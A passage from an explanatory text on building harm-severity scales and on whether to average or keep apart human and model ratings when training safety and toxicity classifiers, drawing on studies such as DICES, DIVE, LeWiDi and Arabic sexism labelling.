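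A scale can also come entirely from one model's comparisons. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compare all 231 pairs of 22 harms. The harms included leaking a meeting schedule, threatening to reveal an affair, faking an evacuation order and causing a hundred deaths. The researchers asked about each pair in five wordings and both orders, recorded the probability of each answer, and fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to the averaged probabilities.

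The scale matched the model's judgment of which harm was more severe in 98% of the pairs. The four or five exceptions were mostly between harms that the model judged about equally severe. The scale also predicted 96% of the judgments on pairs that Jaipersaud and Creager withheld from the fitting. Leaving out any one wording, or using only one order of the options, barely changed the ranking (correlations of at least 0.96). Like any scale built from comparisons alone, the scale has no true zero.

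These checks show that the model has a stable order of severity. They are much weaker evidence that severity is a quantity, because they test only which harm the model ranks as worse, not by how much. Suppose the model ranks A above B and B above C, each with a probability of 90%. On a Bradley-Terry scale, it should rank A above C with a probability of 98.8%. If the real figure is 91%, the distances don't add up, but all three comparisons still fit the same order. The distances also depend on the model's confidence, which Licht and colleagues found varies with model size and prompting method.

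A single rater's consistency does not show that everyone shares one scale. A person who ranked the 22 harms alphabetically would never contradict themselves, and another model could be just as consistent but rank the harms differently. Jaipersaud and Creager set out to predict one model's choices. That model's own ranking is enough to do this, and they did not compare it with people's rankings.

The nine models on the Berkeley questions are better evidence of a shared order, because they come from eight companies and their combined ranking resembles the human one. But they are not independent raters, because developers train them on much of the same text and often have them refuse similar requests. They may therefore share mistakes as well as insights. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing which items remain hard for people and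 for language models to judge after a psychometric model has accounted for other differences.

Language models would be convenient subjects for a direct test of whether differences in severity can be measured or severity can only be ranked. The test, called double cancellation, requires so many repeated comparisons that human raters would tire. If a model passed, its own judgements would have the structure of a quantity, and researchers could then ask people to make the most informative comparisons.

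## Averaging ratings or keeping them apart in training data

Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, give the example of a tweet that called April Fools' Day the one day of the year when fake news is acceptable and joked that Donald Trump would be loving it. Three people labelled it 0 (not offensive) and three labelled it 2 (offensive). The mean is 1, or "maybe", which none of the six chose. Anyone who trains a classifier on such ratings, whether they come from people or from several language models, has to decide whether to merge them first.

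### The case for averaging

The argument for merging ratings into one label has four premises:

1. All raters see the same severity, and each rating is that severity plus an error.
2. The errors of different raters are independent.
3. Averaging cancels independent errors.
4. A deployed system has to make one decision about each item.

That averaging cancels independent errors is arithmetic. If errors have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n ratings has a typical error of σ/√n, so 100 raters are ten times as precise as one. If the errors of any two raters correlate at ρ, however, the variance of the mean is

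σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of just 0.2, 100 raters are about as precise as five independent ones.

It is an empirical question whether raters perceive the same severity and differ only through error. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect used a written definition to label every comment in that dialect as sexist or not. All three agreed on 66% of the comments. When the raters saw 96 comments a second time, they gave the same label 93.4% of the time on average.

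Momentary errors can explain only a small part of the splits. If every rater has the same probability p of calling a particular comment sexist on any occasion, one rater's two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and three raters split with probability 3p(1 − p), which is 1.5 times as large. Raters contradicted themselves 6.6% of the time, so momentary errors alone should have split them on about 10% of the comments.

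Different thresholds for calling a comment sexist explain some of the remaining disagreement. Individual Moroccan raters labelled between 33% and 55% of comments sexist. But the three Egyptian raters were almost equally strict, at 32% to 36%. If the Egyptian raters had ranked the comments identically and differed only in their thresholds, they would have split on about 4% of comments. Momentary errors would raise that to roughly 14%, but these raters split on nearly 30%. So about half of their disagreement seems to be over which comments are more sexist. These estimates are rough, because few comments were repeated and raters may have remembered their first answers.

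It is also doubtful that raters' errors are independent. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, released 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Every conversation was rated by the same 123 Americans, 19 of whom the researchers later excluded for poor work. The majority verdict of the remaining 104 differed from that of safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% only the experts saw a problem, and in 4% only the crowd did. Independent errors would mostly have cancelled among so many people, so the crowd must have shared something that set it apart from the experts, such as a higher threshold for calling a reply unsafe or a different reading of the rules.

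*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) fitted simple rules to each rater's labels in the same data and compared them with rules fitted to the experts' labels. Some raters shared a mistake: they had called a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Adding more raters who make this mistake makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the error.

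A platform has to either show or hide each post, but that is a weak reason to merge the training labels. The platform can make this decision after training, by combining a model's predictions of how different raters would judge the post, and it can decide differently in different countries.

### The case for keeping ratings apart

People who want to keep individual ratings argue that raters differ systematically, that majority votes discard minority views, and that a model trained on the mean matches no rater's judgments.

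Rastogi and colleagues designed DIVE, the image set that includes the man under red paint, to look for systematic differences. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, defined by gender, three age bands and five ethnicities, and collected about 32 responses per image. The differences between broad groups were small. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and white raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest raters. When the researchers asked how harmful other people would find the images, the gender and ethnicity figures fell to 0.52 and 0.53, so the wording of the question affects how far apart groups appear.

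Raters in narrower groups sometimes agreed more with one another. The youngest Black raters agreed with one another about 1.4 times as much as with everyone else, while the ratio for white raters as a whole was 1.06.

Small differences in average ratings can still change whether an image counts as safe. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from all other raters, then counted the images for which only the group's average was above the cut-off in at least half the draws. Black, Latinx and South Asian raters each had 24 to 28 such images out of the 450 chosen for possible bias. That is about 6%, but the researchers had selected the set for controversy, so the share should be lower for ordinary content.

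A majority vote discards such verdicts whenever the group is outnumbered. This matters most for hate speech, because the people a comment attacks are often a minority of its raters. Muhumuza and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that the majority may be systematically wrong in such cases. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe. Groups also disagreed with one another. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters found this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. The groups that differed least from the overall majority were mostly the largest ones, since they largely determine it.

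That the mean fits nobody is true of the April Fools' tweet but not of most items. If four raters give 1, 2, 2 and 3, a mean of 2 suits two of them exactly and is one label away from the others. Zhang and Çöltekin propose an opposition index to tell the two situations apart:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of raters who chose the bottom, middle and top of the scale. The tweet scores 1, the maximum, and the item labelled 1, 2, 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 scores 0.25. The case against averaging is strongest for a minority of items. Saakyan and colleagues found that about a tenth of items were unsafe to only one cultural quadrant, and fewer under stricter cut-offs.

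### Eight ways to use seven ratings

Suppose a joke mocks a saint whom many people in country B revere. Four raters in country A label it 1, 1, 1 and 2, and three raters in country B label it 3, 4 and 4. A platform hides anything that scores 2 or more.

| Method | Result for the joke | What raters must have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (most common label) | 1 | The meaning of each label |
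| Median | 2 | The meaning of each label |
| Mean | 2.29 | The meaning of each label and the size of the steps |
| Model-adjusted score | 1.86 | The order and spacing of items, but not thresholds |
| Label distribution | 43% chose 1, 14% chose 2, 14% chose 3, 29% chose 4 | Nothing, if the aim is only to predict answers |
| One prediction per rater | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | Nothing until someone combines the predictions |
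| Chosen jury, half from each country | 2.46 | The same as for the mean |
| Regional thresholds | Visible in A, hidden in B | The order of items |

The project would hide the joke if it used the median or the mean, but leave it up if it used the most common label. The mean also changes if the project renumbers the labels, as in the example with a top label of 10.

A model-adjusted score corrects for raters' strictness, using their labels on other items. Suppose raters in B usually label the same items one point higher than raters in A. A crude correction subtracts 1 from B's labels for the joke, which gives a mean of 1.86. (A Rasch model would make the correction in log-odds.) Adding 1 to A's labels instead gives 2.86, so the analyst has to choose one group's strictness as the standard and set the cut-off to match. After the correction, raters in B still rate the joke 1.4 points higher than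 raters in A, which suggests that they find it worse relative to other items.

To train on label distributions, also called soft labels, a developer has the model predict what share of raters would choose each label. Earth mover's distance measures the model's error by how far its probabilities would have to shift along the scale to match the raters' choices. An error of three labels counts three times as much as an error of one, which treats the steps between labels as equal. Zhang and Çöltekin also test a measure that uses only the order of the labels. It turns the scale into separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a rater chose 2 or more. For the joke, 57% of raters chose 2 or more, 43% chose 3 or more and 29% chose 4.

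In 2022, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed giving a model a separate output, or head, for each rater. All the heads share the layers that process the text, but each learns from only one rater's labels. The model can then predict seven ratings for a new joke, and the platform can choose how to combine them. In the same year, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning, which also predicts individual raters' ratings but has the user choose the jury. The joke scores 2.46 if the two countries have equal weight and 3.67 if the jury is drawn only from country B.

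Regional thresholds need the least agreement of any method that still produces one ranking. Suppose the joke is the 300th worst of 1,000 comments. If country A hides the worst 200 and country B hides the worst 400, the joke stays up in A and disappears in B. The countries have to agree on the order of the comments, but not on what the labels or the distances between comments mean. The gap of 1.4 that remained after the correction suggests that they disagree about this joke. If so, each country would need its own ranking, at least for religious content.

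### Arrow's theorem and common grades

The table raises the question of what a project can do if raters have nothing in common except that each of them can rank the items. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, has a discouraging answer. Suppose three raters rank items X, Y and Z from worst to mildest as follows:

- Rater 1: X, Y, Z
- Rater 2: Y, Z, X
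- Rater 3: Z, X, Y

Two of the three annotators find X worse than Y, two find Y worse than Z, and two find Z worse than X. The majority judgements form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other rule avoids all such problems. With three or more items, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet these four conditions:

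- It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
- If every rater finds X worse than Y, the collective ranking also puts X above Y.
- The collective order of X and Y depends only on how raters order those two items.
- No single rater's ranking always decides the result.

Asking raters for numbers doesn't help if each rater uses the numbers in their own way. Changing one rater's numbers without changing their order should then leave the combined result unchanged, so the numbers carry no more information than a ranking. Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds even if the distances between one person's numbers are meaningful, as long as one person's numbers can't be compared with another's.

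Grades with a common meaning do help. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who proposed a voting method called majority judgement in 2007, have voters grade each candidate in words that everyone understands alike, then compare the median grades. Suppose the three raters use the labels 0 to 4 in this way:

| Rater | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Median | 3 | 2 | 1 |

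The rankings are the same as before, but the medians now put the items in a clear order. Each item's median depends only on its own grades, so adding another item can't change it. The drawback is that Z gets a milder median than X, even though two of the three raters find Z worse.

The method also works only if the grades mean the same thing to every rater. If rater 2 used higher numbers, giving 2, 4 and 3 instead of 0, 2 and 1, every median would be 3 and the medians would no longer rank the items. Defining each level in writing, with examples, therefore improves the median more than adding raters does.

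Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. It applies to rules that must work for any set of rankings, but when raters largely agree, majority votes rarely produce a cycle, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Cycles are more likely with a racist post, a nude and a mocking joke about religion, which raters order differently, than with an insult, an assault and a massacre, which they order the same way.

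### Whether training on disagreement helps

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several of these choices in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany use a five-point scale to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender, with about three raters per answer. They then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways, fine-tuned seven language models on the results, and measured how much less toxic the models became.

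| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a label | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. But averaging did nearly as well as keeping them all, and the difference was not significant. The evidence therefore favours using every rating over discarding some, but gives little reason to avoid averaging. Unanimous ratings may have done badly mainly because raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, which left little data. Lower toxicity, as judged by another language model, also doesn't show that the trained models reflect minority views better.

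The experiment supports graded labels more clearly. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when Ali and colleagues dropped the neutral answers and converted the rest to yes or no.

In a November 2026 study of Arabic comments, Bazaid and Zubiaga compared three ways of training two small Arabic language models: on majority labels, on label distributions, and with a separate output head for each rater. The three methods predicted the majority verdict about equally well, with average F1 scores between 0.751 and 0.755. Predictions of the share of raters who would call a comment sexist were off by an average of 25 percentage points with majority labels, 24 with label distributions and 23.5 with separate heads. Most of these differences were within the margin of error.

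Models trained on distributions usually matched the raters more closely on comments that split them but less closely on unanimous ones, a trade-off that doesn't show in the averages. A model that became less certain about every comment would produce the same pattern. None of the models could reliably predict which comments would split the raters. The best scored 0.67 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.6 for a simple model based only on which words a comment contained.

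Zhang and Çöltekin had similar results with English comments. The correlation between the predicted and actual spread of ratings was at best 0.39 for offensive posts, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity. Their models also tended to underestimate opposition on the most polarised items. Much of the disagreement may depend on who happens to rate an item, which a model can't predict from the text.

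Separate ratings were more useful for finding out what mistakes models make. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the best small model had similar F1 scores against the majority labels (0.80 and 0.77), but erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Terra often flagged religious advice about modest dress, which the raters mostly did not consider sexist. The small models missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three raters had called sexist, compared with 3% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

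A project may also want to predict how particular people will rate an item. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition of Learning with Disagreements, a competition for models that predict how raters will differ. The 2023 edition included hate speech, but this one covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and logical inference. Teams predicted both the distribution of labels and each rater's label, and the three best systems derived the distribution from their predictions for individual raters.

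The winning system put as many of a rater's earlier labels as possible into a language model's prompt. Its predictions of sarcasm ratings were off by an average of 16% of the scale's length, compared with 24% for always guessing the most common label. For irony, it got 29% of the labels wrong, compared with 32% for the same method of guessing. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which also relied on examples of each rater's labels. Every rater in the test had appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether such systems can predict the labels of new raters.

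*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) describes a model that predicts how groups of raters, rather than individuals, will label a comment. The model has one head for each ethnic group of raters and one for each group that a comment targets. With four groups of each kind, it needs eight heads instead of the 16 needed to cover every combination. On the Berkeley comments, it predicted how members of the targeted group would label a comment with an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.55 and 0.49 for two other models that use demographic information.

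Gupta and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained on majority labels, so the study doesn't show how much a project loses by merging ratings. Within each group, keeping individual labels instead of merging them made almost no difference (0.65 against 0.64).

### What separate ratings cost

For many projects, rating a wider range of items will be worth more than recording disagreement about a few in detail. DIVE's participants each received $22.50 for rating about 50 images. For the 637 whose ratings the researchers analysed, that comes to about $14,300, or $14 per image. Five raters per image would have cost around $2,250 in total. The 123 raters of the DICES conversations produced 43,050 sets of answers, enough to cover 8,610 conversations with five raters each.

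Large crowds also tend to produce few ratings per person. Ali and colleagues' participants rated five answers each, far too few to train a separate head for each person. Bazaid and Zubiaga's raters labelled more than 2,000 comments each, but each dialect had only three raters. A model that predicts their labels perfectly has learned the views of three people aged 20 to 31, which is a weak basis for decisions about Egypt or Morocco.

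Projects can pool raters by demographic group to get around this, but they risk stereotyping them. Among Ali and colleagues' raters, agreement about toxicity within groups such as women, conservatives or Black participants was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that demographics had little relation to ratings in DICES but a stronger one in a large set of toxic comments. In PLURIHARMS, raters' traits alone explained 2% of the variance. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using their group findings to predict individuals. In the Learning with Disagreements competition, demographic details added almost nothing to the winning system once it had examples of a rater's labels, though they helped some smaller models.

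Asking a language model to answer as a member of a group is even cheaper. When Rastogi and colleagues gave a small Gemma model a rater's age, gender and ethnicity, the rank correlation between its ratings and people's rose from 0.02 to about 0.23. Information the model had learned about the groups can't easily explain this rise, because the groups differed so little from one another. Mentioning a person at all may have changed how the model processed the task. Giving it the wrong group's details would be a good test, since the correlation should fall if the model uses any information about the groups.

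Finally, even when ratings are kept separate, someone has to decide how much each group's judgments should count. Data on disagreement can show whom each choice would affect, but not which choice is fair. Gupta and colleagues' method requires a weight for each group of raters and each target. All the weight can go to members of the targeted group, on the grounds that they know the harm best, or every group can get the same weight. The joke about the saint scores 3.67 with the first choice and 2.46 with the second. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's, so that the system flags whatever any group considers unsafe. This protects minorities from content they find harmful but lets the strictest group decide what everyone else can see, even when that group objects to another minority's speech.

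### Writing the standard down

Guideline-based labelling settles the choice between averaging ratings and keeping them apart before anyone rates an item. If the guidelines assign level 1 to mocking a religious figure and level 3 to mocking believers, the joke about the saint is a 1 regardless of how raters in country B feel about it. Because the guidelines define a right answer, the first premise of averaging is true by design, and taking the majority or median of several labels is a sensible way to catch mistakes.

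In practice the definition always leaves gaps. Bazaid and Zubiaga's raters got at least 95% of the clear-cut test comments right but disagreed on a third of all comments. Oesterling and colleagues found examples of such gaps when they reanalysed DICES. Some raters thought a chatbot acted unsafely when it changed the subject without contradicting a harmful statement, and others objected when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled both kinds of reply safe, but the instructions did not clearly cover them. Better training can correct raters who judge the wrong part of a conversation, but an unclear rule needs rewriting, and the new wording will often favour one group's values over another's.

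Guidelines also influence what raters notice. Wang and colleagues found that the instructions people received affected which images they flagged and the moral reasons they gave. Labels made under a policy are therefore poor evidence of what the public finds severe, even if raters agree closely.

A company that operates in several countries can write more than one policy. Averaging labels across those policies would make no sense, since the same item may be rated 3 under one and 1 under another, but a model can learn from all of them if each label is stored with the policy the rater applied. The individual labels within each policy are also worth keeping, because when trained raters repeatedly disagree about the same kind of item, the policy's writers can see which rule to clarify.
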